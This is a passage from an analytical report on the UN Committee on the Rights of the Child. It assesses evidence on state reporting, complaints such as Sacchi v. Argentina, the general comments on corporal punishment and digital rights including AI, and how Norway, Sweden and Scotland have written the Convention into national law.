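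The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a case about 107 suspected gang members who died in a Honduran prison. In 2012 it ordered reparations that incorporated recommendations from three UN committees, including the Committee on the Rights of the Child, to change or repeal the offence of unlawful association. Honduras had no legal duty to follow the committees' recommendations, but the court's order was binding. Most of Europe and Latin America have a regional human rights court that can do this, but Asia has none.

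### Do outcomes improve?

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, used original data on reports to the UN's Committee Against Torture. They concluded that taking part in the reporting process made torture and inhumane treatment less pervasive, and they traced part of the effect to shadow reports, press coverage and debates in legislatures. In a 2018 article, they linked repeated reviews to less discrimination against women. In both studies, the benefit grew with each round. Creamer and Simmons later described the effects as "modest, but clearly detectable".

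Governments that report might be the ones already improving, in which case reporting may not be the cause of their progress. Creamer and Simmons found that reporting states started out no better at respecting rights than the others, and that undemocratic governments and those with poor records did not systematically avoid reporting. Wealth is harder to rule out as an explanation. Richer states are much more likely to report, since they can pay people to compile laws and data, and they may improve for the same reason. The two studies use several statistical techniques to deal with such problems, but controls may not fully capture a state's competence, which leaves some doubt about the result.

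The reviewed studies include no equivalent for the Convention, as none tests whether children do better in states that have been through many rounds with the Committee than in states that have been through few. Such a study could draw on Creamer and Simmons's scores for the Convention's reports from 1992 to 2014 and on yearly vaccination and school enrolment figures, which cover many of the same countries.

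How well the results for torture carry over to children's rights is debatable. Creamer and Simmons treat torture as a hard test because it touches on security and policing, where governments resist outsiders. If reporting helps there, it should help on subjects where governments resist less. But a minister can order police officers to stop beating prisoners, because they work for the state. Much of what the Convention requires costs money, and Gauri's work on compliance suggests that expense matters most in those cases. Child labour and the privacy of children using phone apps also depend on employers, parents and companies that do not attend the reviews in Geneva.

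Jasper Krommendijk reached a gloomier conclusion in his 2014 book on UN reporting in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, subtitled *Paper-pushing or Policy Prompting?* He drew on interviews and, in Creamer and Simmons's summary, found that officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the process. This counts against the learning mechanism in particular. These three governments have competent civil services and send good reports, so their officials should be among the most likely to have the time and training to absorb recommendations.

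Officials in countries with good records may feel they have little to learn. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, objects that studies confined to Western democracies leave out repressive states, where compliance is harder and there is most room for improvement. Both points could be true, in which case reporting might do little in Finland but more in a country where a critical UN document is one of the few things a campaigner can safely cite to a minister.

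Examples from poorer countries offer some support. Creamer and Simmons cite research on African states by Connie de la Vega and colleagues, who credit reporting under the Convention and three other treaties with helping governments develop the capacity to legislate. Their examples include laws to improve access to education and nutrition in Namibia and a law against human trafficking in Algeria. Researchers picked out these success stories, so they show that reporting can help but not how often it does. Creamer and Simmons describe the legislative response as gradual and selective.

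### States that file late, stay away or take offence

Many governments have also failed to submit initial reports under the Convention's two older protocols, on children in armed conflict and on the sale of children. The first has 173 parties and the second 178, according to the UN's *Closing of session* (2026). Of these, 37 had not sent their initial report on armed conflict and 47 had not sent theirs on the sale of children, or about one party in five and one in four, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Holds Seventeenth Informal Meeting* (2026), a summary of a January meeting with governments. The Committee received only one report under either protocol in 2025.

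Creamer and Simmons attribute non-reporting mainly to weak administrations. They found little sign of "reporting fatigue", which critics often blame and which supposes that governments are worn out by too many treaties. States that had joined more treaties were more likely to report, and having filed once did not make a state less likely to file again. If weak administration is the main cause, trained staff and a template would do more to get the overdue reports filed than condemnation would.

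Capacity does not explain everything, though. In January the Committee's chair, Sophie Kiladze, complained that a growing number of states were cancelling their dialogues, sometimes at the last minute. A government that has written its report and then cancels is more likely to be avoiding questions than short of staff.

Public criticism can also backfire. At the same meeting, Eritrea protested about a press release on its review. According to the release, the Committee had urged Eritrea to legislate against child marriage and female genital mutilation, but Eritrea said it already had strict laws against both. Its representative said the release had caused a backlash at home that could keep the country from taking part again. Kiladze called the incident very regrettable. Because the Committee cannot compel attendance, a mistake like this can lose it a government's cooperation, even if the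 government is partly using the mistake as an excuse.

The Committee also does not routinely check between reviews whether a state has acted. Other UN treaty committees pick out urgent recommendations and ask for a progress report before the next full review. Creamer and Simmons note that the Committee on the Rights of the Child gave up its follow-up procedure for lack of resources. It has since planned mid-term reviews, but Kiladze told governments in January that the unpredictable schedule and an "enormous backlog" made it hard to move ahead with them. A follow-up procedure might have caught Argentina's unfinished national plan in 2020.

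### A review system short of money

In 2024 the UN cancelled a pre-session, which cost the Committee its confidential hearings on eight countries. Human Rights Watch blamed member states that had not paid their dues. The disruption has since become much worse. A UN official told the Committee that the UN's human rights treaty committees lost more than 30% of their meeting time in 2025 (UN Geneva, 2026). For the Committee, this meant no pre-session in May 2025, no session or full pre-session that September, and no pre-session in January 2026 (Child Rights Connect, 2026). The UN then cancelled the May 2026 session as well, delaying the reviews of eight more states.

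One of these cancellations delayed Malaysia's review by four months. Malaysia joined the Convention in 1995, so its fourth report was due in 2012 under the treaty's timetable. The Committee planned to examine the country's second, third and fourth reports together in September 2025, but the UN cancelled that session. Child Rights Connect's *100th session is cancelled* announced that nine country reviews would move to January and that outside groups could send further information until 15 December. Malaysia had its hearing in January 2026, and the Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Concluding observations on the combined 2nd to 4th periodic reports of Malaysia* (2026) came out on 26 February. Burkina Faso and Uganda, which were on the same list, had to wait until September 2026.

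The Committee's backlog is now delaying some states' reports. Under the simplified procedure, a government waits for the Committee's questions before it writes its report, and the backlog delayed those questions. The Committee has tried to catch up by agreeing its lists of questions in writing between sessions. But at the recent rate of reviews, it would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if no new reports arrived.

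Long delays between reviews matter because the best evidence that reporting works concerns repeated reviews. Creamer and Simmons advised the UN against formally adopting an eight-year gap because officials, journalists and campaigners would lose interest. At the current pace, the gap is already longer. A minister who receives recommendations today will almost certainly have left office by the next review, and so will most of the civil servants who attended the session in Geneva.

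In June 2026 the UN General Assembly changed a long-standing rule to ease the cash shortage, though Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) warned that severe problems remained. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) records a statement that Child Rights Connect delivered on 30 September for 185 organisations, asking governments to renew their political and financial commitment to the committees. Governments can weaken the committees' scrutiny by paying late, without voting against it. The same weakness threatens any treaty that depends on self-reporting, including the 2024 AI treaty.

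### Complaints, and the children who sued over the climate

Unlike the reporting cycle, the complaints procedure produces rulings on individual cases. Hynd Ayoubi Idrissi, a Committee member, told governments in January 2026 that the Committee had received nearly 1,000 complaints since the procedure began, and had registered 276 and decided 179. The *Report on the Decisions of the Committee on Admissibility* (2024), a paper from the Leiden Children's Rights Observatory, points out that many complaints fail before the Committee considers whether a right was violated. The working group that handles complaints did not meet for over a year because of the funding crisis.

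Ayoubi Idrissi also said that states had implemented around 95% of the Committee's decisions. That would be a high rate for unenforceable rulings, but the figure is the Committee's own. Of the ten follow-up cases it dealt with that month, the Committee judged two fully implemented and one partly implemented, and left seven open. These figures are consistent only if the seven open cases are unusually difficult, or if the 95% includes decisions that required little or nothing of the state.

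Independent evidence comes from Schoner's study of complaints against repressive governments under the civil and political rights treaty. After the UN's Human Rights Committee ruled that a government had violated the treaty, the worst physical abuses declined, but only briefly. The decline came from cases in which a civil society organisation represented the victim. A complaint alone had no such effect, and neither did a ruling that found no violation. This is the same mobilisation mechanism, but here researchers can see more clearly what triggered it.

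On 23 September 2019, sixteen young people from twelve countries, including Chiara Sacchi of Argentina and Greta Thunberg of Sweden, filed the same complaint with the Committee on the Rights of the Child against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. In the case, *Sacchi v. Argentina*, they argued that these states had violated their rights to life, health and culture by failing to cut greenhouse gas emissions. One complainant, Deborah Adegbile, had repeatedly gone to hospital in Lagos with asthma attacks that the complaint linked to heat and pollution.

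Argentina replied that it could not be responsible for a heatwave in France or a rising sea in the Marshall Islands, because it had no power over children there. It also said the complaint was too general, that most past emissions predated its acceptance of the procedure in 2015, and that Sacchi should have gone to Argentine courts first. The young people answered that Argentina controlled the sources of emissions on its territory, and that those emissions foreseeably harmed children elsewhere.

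The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (22 September 2021) sided with the young people on cross-border harm. The Committee accepted that a child abroad can fall under a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls the source of the emissions and its conduct is causally linked to the harm. It did not accept as a defence that many other countries had contributed too. It also accepted that these children had suffered enough harm to count as victims.

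The Committee then declared the case inadmissible because the complainants had not tried the national courts. They had argued that this would be futile because Argentine procedure could block claims by people living abroad and Argentine courts could not rule on the conduct of other states. The Committee answered that doubts about winning did not excuse them from trying, and that the immunity of foreign states did not prevent them from suing Argentina in its own courts. It never decided whether Argentina had violated anyone's rights.

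Lawyers disagreed about the decision. Two contributors to the blog AfricLaw, Muhumuza and Wepukhulu, defended it as an application of settled rules. AfricLaw's *UNCRC climate decision is a missed opportunity* replied that the Committee should have admitted the case. The rule sensibly gives a state the chance to put things right before an international body steps in. But it is especially hard on children, who would have had to sue in five countries, mostly far from home, and could easily have turned eighteen before the last appeal.

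The reasoning on cross-border harm could apply to technology, because a state can control a company on its territory whose product harms children elsewhere. In practice it would reach few of the leading AI developers. Two of the *Sacchi* complainants were American, but they could not bring a complaint against the United States because it has not ratified the Convention. China has ratified it but has not accepted the complaints procedure.

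## Do the Committee's general comments change law and practice?

The Committee now reviews about 15 states a year, but a general comment goes to all 196 parties at once. By 2023 the Committee had published 26 general comments, on subjects from juvenile justice to climate change. If they change national laws, they are an easy way to keep a 1989 treaty up to date.

### Who writes them and who accepts them

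The Committee picks a subject, publishes a draft and invites comments from governments, UN agencies, campaigners and children. It then revises and adopts the text. Governments can object to a draft but have no vote on it, and no parliament ratifies the result.

People outside the Committee can do much of the work on a general comment. The campaigning charity 5Rights Foundation chaired the steering committee for General Comment No. 25 (2021), on children's rights in the digital environment, according to its own *Five years of General comment No. 25*. The charity's founder, Beeban Kidron, a member of Britain's House of Lords, helped to develop the text, and Australia's online safety regulator contributed to the drafting. Children also contributed, and 5Rights Foundation (2024) maintains that the Committee took their views into account.

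Legally, a general comment is advice. Defenders of the comments argue that states gave the Committee the job of examining their reports, which it cannot do without deciding what the articles mean. They conclude that a government that disagrees should offer a better reading of the text. Opponents reply that only the parties to a treaty can settle its meaning, and that experts who keep widening the duties hold governments to promises they never made.

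Judges have given weight to the views of UN treaty committees but have not always accepted them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice gave "great weight" to the views of the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, but added that it had no duty to follow them. In 2021 the court rejected the UN racial discrimination committee's reading of the words "national origin". Judges who cite the Committee on the Rights of the Child, as the European Court of Human Rights did in the Maslov case, are likewise free to ignore it.

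Campaigners sometimes overstate the force of the Committee's general comments. NetFamilyNews, a blog about children and technology, quoted Doughty Street Chambers, a group of British barristers, calling No. 25 an "explicit obligation" on states. It is an obligation only in the weak sense that the Committee will ask governments about it.

Some governments reject even that. When the UN General Assembly negotiated a resolution on children's rights in 2023, Iran objected that general comments have no legal force and do not speak for the UN's member states. Nigeria dissociated itself from the references to General Comment No. 25, complaining that the draft's approach to children's privacy ignored parents' right to supervise them. Iraq had reservations about letting children consent to sharing personal data. Sylwander (2026) reports these objections in *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General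 comment No. 25*, the widest survey of the comment's influence.

The resolution passed by consensus and took note of general comment No. 25. The Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, left it out. Some governments had argued that negotiators should not treat general comments as agreed language, and business representatives had warned about the cost of compliance. But a government that rejects a comment in UN negotiations can still use it in domestic policy. Nigerian officials cited No. 25 in their 2023 policy on digital learning as a reason to bring internet access to poor and rural pupils.

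### The ban on hitting children

The Convention never mentions corporal punishment. Article 19 obliges states to protect children from "all forms of physical or mental violence", and in General Comment No. 8 (2006) the Committee read those words as requiring a ban on all corporal punishment, including by parents at home. Its definition covers any force intended to cause "some degree of pain or discomfort, however light", and WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) repeats it. The Committee acknowledged that the drafting records contain no discussion of corporal punishment, but argued that the meaning of a human rights treaty develops over time.

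Many governments did not think they had promised this. Singapore joined the Convention with a declaration that the treaty allows "judicious" corporal punishment. Canada's Supreme Court pointed out in 2004 that the Convention does not explicitly require a ban, and upheld the legal defence for parents who use reasonable force. No. 8 is a good test of what a general comment can do because the Committee asked for one specific change that the treaty's text did not spell out, and anyone can check whether a country has made it.

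*Law Reform, Child Maltreatment and the UN Convention* (Polonko, Lombardo and Bolling, 2016) reports that 9% of 179 states, or about 16, had banned corporal punishment in every setting by the end of 2005. End Corporal Punishment, a campaign that also advises governments on law reform, now counts 70 states with such bans and says 25 more have committed to one. Few of the 70 are large, and Brazil is the only one among the ten most populous countries, so the bans protect just 15% of the world's children. In 15 states, including Pakistan, Nigeria and Malaysia, no setting has a complete ban, including prisons and schools.

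Sixteen states banned all corporal punishment of children in the 27 years up to 2005, and 54 have done so in the 20 years since. Bans were already speeding up before General Comment No. 8, so the increase is weaker evidence of the comment's influence than it looks. Sweden passed the first ban in 1979, and Finland, Norway and Austria followed before the UN adopted the Convention. Eleven of the 16 came between 1997 and 2005, a rate of about 1.2 a year. At that rate, another 24 states would have passed bans by the end of 2025, 30 fewer than did. Those 30 are a rough estimate of the combined effect of No. 8 and everything else that changed after 2005. The estimate could be too low, because the pace might otherwise have slowed once the most willing governments had acted.

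Much else changed too. A UN study of violence against children, also published in 2006, urged governments to ban corporal punishment everywhere. The Council of Europe launched a campaign against smacking in 2008. In decisions published in 2015, the expert committee that monitors the European Social Charter, a treaty on social rights, found Ireland and France in breach of the Charter. Ireland banned corporal punishment that year and France in 2019. South Africa's ban came from its Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2019 that the parental defence violated the national constitution.

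Work towards some of the bans that followed No. 8 also began before it. New Zealand's ban became law in 2007, but a member of parliament had introduced the bill in 2005. The Committee had criticised Argentina in 2002 for having no explicit ban, four years before No. 8 and 12 years before Argentina passed one. Eight states passed bans in 2014, including Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Nicaragua. Any of them could have been responding to the Committee's reviews, the comment, campaigners or a neighbour's example.

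General Comment No. 8 probably did help campaigners, because it turned a vague article into a clear demand. But it was one of several pressures for a ban, and the dates alone are not enough to establish that it was decisive in any country. A better test would be to read the parliamentary debates behind the 54 bans and count how often speakers used the comment to argue for a ban.

### Do bans reduce hitting?

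Polonko and colleagues used UNICEF surveys from 74 countries that asked children what their parents normally did when they misbehaved. The share who answered "beat me" averaged 3.3% in countries with a full ban on corporal punishment and 15.4% in countries without one.

Most of that gap may not be due to the bans. In the same study, 6.3 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in countries with a ban, against 50.6 elsewhere. A law against smacking cannot have prevented 44 deaths per 1,000, so the countries with bans must have differed in other ways, above all in wealth. Polonko and colleagues adjusted for national income when they studied customary and religious law, but not when they studied bans. They call their work exploratory. Because their data on laws stop in 2005, the study cannot test the effect of No. 8.

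The study gives weak evidence that precise laws matter more than general ones. Countries that had written at least some of the Convention's provisions into legislation did no better than the rest. In those countries 14.1% of children reported beatings, against 10.5% elsewhere, a difference that is not statistically significant. This comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of bans, but a law that names a specific act at least gives parents and police something definite to follow.

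Before-and-after studies avoid comparing Sweden with poorer countries. Polonko and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Zolotor and Puzia, who found that both support for corporal punishment and its use fell almost everywhere after a ban. However, attitudes may already have been changing before the bans. Sweden backed its 1979 law with an energetic education campaign, and support for smacking fell over the following decades, but opinion surveys show that it had been falling since the 1960s.

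The effect of a ban is also difficult to measure. WHO warns that bans do not always reduce hitting immediately, and that recorded rates sometimes rise because people become more aware of it and more willing to report it. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, argues that clear law helps in schools, but that teachers also need training in other ways to keep order. An estimated 1.2 billion children still suffer corporal punishment at home each year.

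Bans on hitting children probably speed up its decline where the government also promotes them, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The effect of General Comment No. 8 is smaller still, since it caused only some of the bans.

### What the Committee asks of companies

The Committee can reach companies only through governments. In General Comment No. 16 (2013), on business, it told states to require companies to look for and prevent harm to children, known as due diligence. It also said that a state's duty can cover what a company does abroad if the company has a reasonable link to that state, such as having its headquarters there.

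The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applied the Convention to digital technology, including AI. The Committee warned that software which filters information, profiles children or makes decisions about them can discriminate if its data are biased, incomplete or unfairly obtained. It also asked states to make sure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions, or to limit their opportunities. A chatbot that inferred a child's mood and used it to prolong the conversation would be an obvious example.

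The comment is firmest on profiling. The Committee said states should ban by law the commercial profiling or targeting of children of any age based on their recorded or inferred characteristics. It also wanted to stop advertisers from using software that estimates what a person feels (emotional analytics) on children.

The Committee asked states to require privacy by design, which means that companies build protection into a product from the start instead of leaving children to find the right setting. It also asked states to make companies carry out and publish child rights impact assessments, which examine how a product could affect children. It said that children whose rights a company has violated should have a remedy.

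The profiling ban resembles the smacking ban, because a regulator could check whether a national law contains it. The other demands leave far more to judgement, because the Committee did not say how much bias is too much, or what an impact assessment must find before a company has to withdraw a product.

### Rules that cite No. 25, and rules that would have come anyway

Sylwander searched legal databases, interviewed experts and received 22 submissions through an open call for evidence. The study counts the comment as an influence on a document if the document cites it or if people who contributed to the document say they used it. The second test is generous because campaigners have reason to think their work mattered. 5Rights Foundation, which helped create the comment, also paid for the study. Sylwander discloses the funding and acknowledges that the comment's effect is hard to separate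 from other causes.

The table sets some of the main examples beside the law or model that probably did most to produce each rule.

| Rule | Date | Does it cite No. 25? | Main other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Age Appropriate Design Code | In force September 2020 | No, it came first | Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Irish data regulator's *Fundamentals* | Draft 2020, final 2021 | Yes, in the final text | EU data protection law |
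| UK Online Safety Act | 2023 | No | UK domestic policy |
| Brazil's Resolution 245 | April 2024 | Yes, several times | Brazilian child, consumer and data law |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Yes, in the preamble | EU product safety law |
| Indonesia's Regulation 17 | March 2025 | No | British, Irish, Californian and EU rules |
| UK media regulator's children's codes | 2025 | Yes | Online Safety Act 2023 |

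The British design code, which sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, took force about five months before the Committee adopted No. 25, so the comment cannot have caused it. Kidron and 5Rights had worked on both, so the code may well have influenced the comment. The code could also explain later measures that might otherwise be credited to the comment. Dutch researchers wrote a similar code in 2021, and Indonesian officials consulted the British data regulator while drafting their regulation. Advocates told Sylwander that they had relied on No. 25 when advising Indonesia, but the final regulation does not mention the comment.

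Ireland's *Fundamentals* show that citing a general comment is weak evidence of its influence. Sylwander presents them as one of the clearest cases of General Comment No. 25 shaping national guidance, but the Irish regulator had published a full draft in December 2020, before the Committee adopted the comment. The final 2021 text called the comment an authoritative analysis, which supported a position the regulator already held.

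Brazil is the strongest example of a real effect. In April 2024 its national council on children's rights adopted Resolution 245, which bans commercial profiling of children and advertising targeted at them. The preamble states that general comment No. 25 "binds the interpretation" of the Convention online, a stronger claim than the Committee could make. The Alana Institute, a Brazilian children's organisation, had built its campaign around the comment, and the resolution included its demands. Brazilian law already treated marketing aimed at children as abusive, so the comment's contribution was probably to help extend an existing rule to the internet.

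Brazil's parliament went further in September 2025 with a statute that bans profiling and targeted advertising for minors, prohibits loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents) in children's games, and lets the data protection authority punish companies. According to Sylwander's summary, this law cites No. 25, but the detailed account quotes a citation only from the earlier resolution. Either way, the penalties come from Brazilian law and have no equivalent in the Convention.

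In Australia, General Comment No. 25 affected how the regulator applied a 2024 law barring children under 16 from social media, but not whether parliament passed it. The country's online safety law requires the regulator to "have regard" to the Convention, and the regulator used No. 25 to justify commitments on age checks that collect little data, clear explanations for young users, and a way to challenge decisions. The Committee had stressed children's access to the digital world as well as their safety, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket age limit. One expert told Sylwander that an overly protective approach could "gatekeep" children away from services they have a right to use.

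Sympathetic legislators can still keep General Comment No. 25 out of a statute. In a 2025 debate in the British parliament on protecting children's data, one speaker supported the aim of an amendment but did not want to tie the law to the Convention and the comment, fearing this would create ambiguity. Sylwander found that the media regulator cites the comment in its codes, but campaigners say the regulator does not believe it has a mandate to apply a children's rights framework.

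Judges have hardly used No. 25. Sylwander's search of case-law databases for national courts, the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights found little evidence of citations. Five years is a short time for cases to reach higher courts, and a search mostly in English will have missed some citations. Another of the Committee's comments entered a binding judgment in the Maslov case, but that route is so far almost unused for digital rights.

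The clearest change is in the Committee's own work. Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone (2025), in *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process*, examined 79 state reviews from 2021 to July 2025. At first the Committee raised digital issues unevenly, and mainly in connection with sexual exploitation. By 2025 every review either cited No. 25 or dealt in substance with children's rights online, including AI. In Egypt's review, for instance, the organisation Maat for Peace reported a data breach affecting 72,000 children, and the Committee then recommended reparations and stronger privacy law. Campaigners now have a better chance of being heard by the Committee, but governments still decide whether to follow its recommendations.

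### The Committee on AI

In ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), launched in January 2026, the Committee and its co-signatories concede that the Convention and its protocols do not directly address AI. They say that many provisions of General Comment No. 25 are relevant, but that states need further guidance. IPU (2026), the international organisation of national parliaments, announced that it had signed on 19 January, which at least brings the statement to people who write laws.

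The statement is more specific about AI than No. 25 in several places. Companies that develop or deploy AI "shall" conduct regular audits and child rights impact assessments. These can include classifiers (programs that detect harmful content) and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Companies should collect only the data they need and get informed consent from parents or carers before using a child's personal data. The signatories also want children protected from companies that train language models on their data without consent. States should provide remedies and keep technical standards under review.

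One recommendation is that systems that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, must include safeguards to prevent "unhealthy emotional attachment" by children. The Committee acted much faster than states could have negotiated a new treaty, but the statement contains no definition of unhealthy attachment and no way to measure it. A company could add an hourly reminder that the chatbot is not a person and claim to have complied, and the statement would not settle whether it had.

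In 2026 a group of campaigning organisations quoted the document alongside No. 25 when pressing governments at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their statement, CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, argued that governments now knew what to do but lacked the political will.

Supporters of No. 25 do not claim that it has changed most products. In March 2026, 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026) said that children were still growing up in a digital environment designed without their needs in mind, and that the spread of AI was worsening their commercial exploitation. Some companies have since changed what young users can do with their chatbots, but they have also faced lawsuits and new national laws.

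## What changes when a state writes the Convention into its own law?

When Brazil banned targeted advertising to children, the penalties came from Brazilian law because the Convention has none. A government can go further and make the Convention itself part of national law, as the Committee recommends. Lawyers can then rely on it in ordinary courts, and officials may have to apply it even if they have never heard of the Committee.

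The Convention became national law in Belgium and Spain as soon as they ratified it, according to *The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child* (Lundy, Kilkelly and colleagues, 2012), a study of twelve countries for UNICEF's British branch. In Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, a treaty has little direct force in court until parliament legislates. An earlier UNICEF survey, cited in the study, found that two-thirds of 52 countries had directly incorporated the Convention.

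### Three ways to do it

Direct incorporation makes the Convention's own articles part of domestic law. Norway did this in 2003, so a Norwegian lawyer can cite Article 3, on the child's best interests, in court as Norwegian law. How much that helps depends on the Convention's rank. If it ranks above ordinary statutes, it overrides them when they conflict, but at equal rank a newer or more specific statute may override it.

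An indirect duty requires officials to consider the Convention but doesn't give children a right to any particular outcome. The Welsh Assembly passed a law in 2011 that requires ministers to have "due regard" to the Convention in everything they do, according to ROCK Coalition's *Why Incorporate the CRC* (2019). A Welsh minister who considers the Convention carefully and then closes a youth centre has probably met the duty.

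Piecemeal reform, which Lundy and colleagues call sectoral incorporation, writes parts of the Convention into separate statutes. Sweden worked this way for decades. It put the child's best interests into its social services law in 1998 and strengthened the principle in its family code in 2006. Its 2005 immigration act requires officials to hear children unless this is inappropriate. With such statutes in place, a social worker can follow the Convention by following domestic law. However, UNICEF's survey found that piecemeal reform concentrated on child protection, the family and juvenile justice, and neglected civil rights, including privacy. The EU similarly plans to apply the AI Convention through its AI Act.

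*Incorporation of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child*, the journal version of the twelve-country study, also distinguishes full incorporation, where the whole Convention becomes law, from partial incorporation, where only some of it does. States often combine these methods. Norway, for example, has the whole Convention in one statute and its best-interests principle in others, such as immigration law.

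### Fifty-eight interviews

Lundy and colleagues first looked at what twelve governments had told the Committee and how it had replied. All of these countries except South Africa were rich. The researchers then studied Australia, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Norway and Spain more closely and interviewed 58 people, including officials, children's ombudspersons, lawyers, academics and campaigners.

Interviewees in Belgium, Norway and Spain, the three of the twelve countries studied that had incorporated the Convention, were more likely to say that people saw children as having rights. They valued incorporation more for what it signalled about children's status than for lawsuits. It also gave sympathetic politicians and officials a "hook" for changing other laws. Some thought a deliberate decision to incorporate, like Norway's, did more than automatic incorporation because it came with public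 debate, but Lundy and colleagues found this hard to establish. The best-interests principle was the provision most likely to be written into other statutes, followed by the child's right to be heard, and few other provisions were. In all twelve countries, asylum-seeking children, indigenous children and children in trouble with the law still fared worse than their peers.

These are the opinions of people who work on children's rights, and someone who campaigned for incorporation for years is unlikely to say it achieved nothing. UNICEF UK commissioned the study to find ways of embedding children's rights in British law, its staff joined the field visits, and the researchers found their interviewees mainly through UNICEF's national committees and contacts. They also chose the six countries partly because their laws seemed to be working.

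The interviews also can't separate the effect of incorporation from that of the surrounding culture. Interviewees reported a general respect for rights in Germany too, though the study does not count Germany among the incorporating countries. Lundy and colleagues say their data did not allow them to credit the Convention with better outcomes for children. The study is good evidence that incorporation might work by changing what officials and politicians consider normal, but weak evidence of how large its effect is.

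### Norway: above ordinary statutes

Norway added the Convention to its Human Rights Act in 2003, so the Convention prevails over any ordinary statute that conflicts with it. A child's lawyer can therefore argue that an official applied a valid statute correctly and still acted unlawfully.

The courts have used this power cautiously. In December 2012, a majority of the Supreme Court upheld decisions refusing residence permits to two families whose children had grown up in Norway. The majority was willing to check whether the authorities had properly assessed the children's interests, but largely left the authorities to weigh those interests against immigration control. Article 3 leaves room for this because it does not specify how much weight the child's interests should get.

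In 2014 Norway also put children's rights into its constitution. The following January, the Supreme Court annulled the expulsion of a Kenyan woman whose young daughter was a Norwegian citizen. The court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and on the new constitutional article, which draws on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Because so many protections overlapped, it is difficult to say how much the 2003 law contributed to the ruling.

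Training also seems to have mattered. Lundy and colleagues report that courses for judges and lawyers in Norway and Belgium led to more cases that cited the Convention. Norwegian children can also complain directly to an ombudsperson, which is much easier than suing.

Incorporation has not protected Norway from serious criticism over its treatment of families. Officials can invoke a child's best interests to justify a bad decision. In *Strand Lobben v. Norway* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had violated the right to family life when they let foster parents adopt a boy against his mother's wishes. The authorities had focused on the child's interests without genuinely weighing them against those of his biological family.

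### Sweden: one law among others

In 2009 the Swedish government told the Committee that it saw no need to write the Convention into national law. Lundy and colleagues attribute this partly to Sweden's strong welfare tradition. The country already had child impact assessments, a national strategy and child-friendly clauses in many statutes, and its courts interpreted legislation in light of treaties.

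There were gaps, though. Lundy and colleagues cite research on asylum cases which found that officials heard children less often than expected under the law. They also cite a concern that officials used the best-interests principle mainly to justify rejections. A survey by the children's ombudsman found that only one in five children aged 11 to 14 knew about the Convention. Campaigners and several parties pressed for incorporation, and parliament agreed in 2018.

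The Convention became Swedish law on 1 January 2020. Lawyers can cite it directly before any court or authority, but it ranks as an ordinary statute and does not automatically override other laws. If a judge cannot reconcile it with another statute, the usual rules apply, such as preferring the more specific one. The law also creates no special claim against the state. Sweden's damages act provides compensation for breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights but has no equivalent provision for children's rights.

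Swedish courts seem to have used the Convention mostly to interpret other statutes, which they could already do before 2020, so the legal change was smaller than the political one. A government inquiry reported in November 2020 that Swedish law largely agreed with the Convention, though it found shortcomings. Another inquiry, in 2023, examined how to make it easier for children to claim their rights, a question that incorporation alone had evidently not settled.

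The law's effect on children is also hard to measure, because the pandemic reached Sweden within weeks of the law coming into force. Any change in schooling or mental health after 2020 could have come from the pandemic.

### Scotland: a right to sue, for some laws

The Scottish Parliament passed its first incorporation bill unanimously on 16 March 2021, according to NEN's *Advancing children's rights in law*, a local news report. The UK government's law officers referred the bill to the UK Supreme Court, which blocked it that October. The court held that parts of the bill would have interfered with Westminster's power to make laws for Scotland, which the Scotland Act 1998 preserves. Scottish ministers narrowed the bill, which became law in January 2024 and took effect on 16 July.

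The Scottish Parliament's *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024) gives children much more concrete remedies than the Swedish law. It makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the Convention's requirements when carrying out a "relevant function". A child can sue the authority or raise the breach in another case. The deadline is one year, but time before the child turns eighteen does not count, so someone wronged at ten has until the age of nineteen. Courts with the power to award damages may do so, and judges must, where practicable, ask the child whether a proposed remedy would work. The Act also formally allows judges to consider the Committee's non-binding general comments and concluding observations.

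The main limit is the term "relevant function", which requires the authority's power to come from Scottish legislation or the common law. The Scottish Human Rights Commission (2026) wrote to UK ministers in August that major laws on education, housing, care and criminal justice fall outside the Act because Westminster passed them before Scotland had its own parliament. The Scottish Parliament now controls these subjects, but it has usually amended the old laws instead of replacing them.

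Public bodies have used this limit to argue that the Act does not apply to them. In the first case, two teenagers facing serious charges in Dundee said the proceedings had breached their rights. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, argued that her power to prosecute children came from a 1995 UK statute (Hall, 2026, *Testing the Scope of the Act*). The High Court disagreed in January 2025, and prosecutors must now take account of the Convention when deciding whether to prosecute a child.

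Glasgow City Council tried a similar argument when it wanted to evict the Stringfellows, a family of travelling showpeople, from the yard where they had lived for more than forty years. After the case began, it emerged that a five-year-old girl lived there. According to Hall's *Community, Culture and Home* (2026), the judge held that the Act applied because the council could choose whether to evict. But the family won under housing law, and the court did not accept that anyone had breached the child's rights. *Rights Empowered* (2026), a review by Together, an alliance of children's organisations, reports that the council has appealed.

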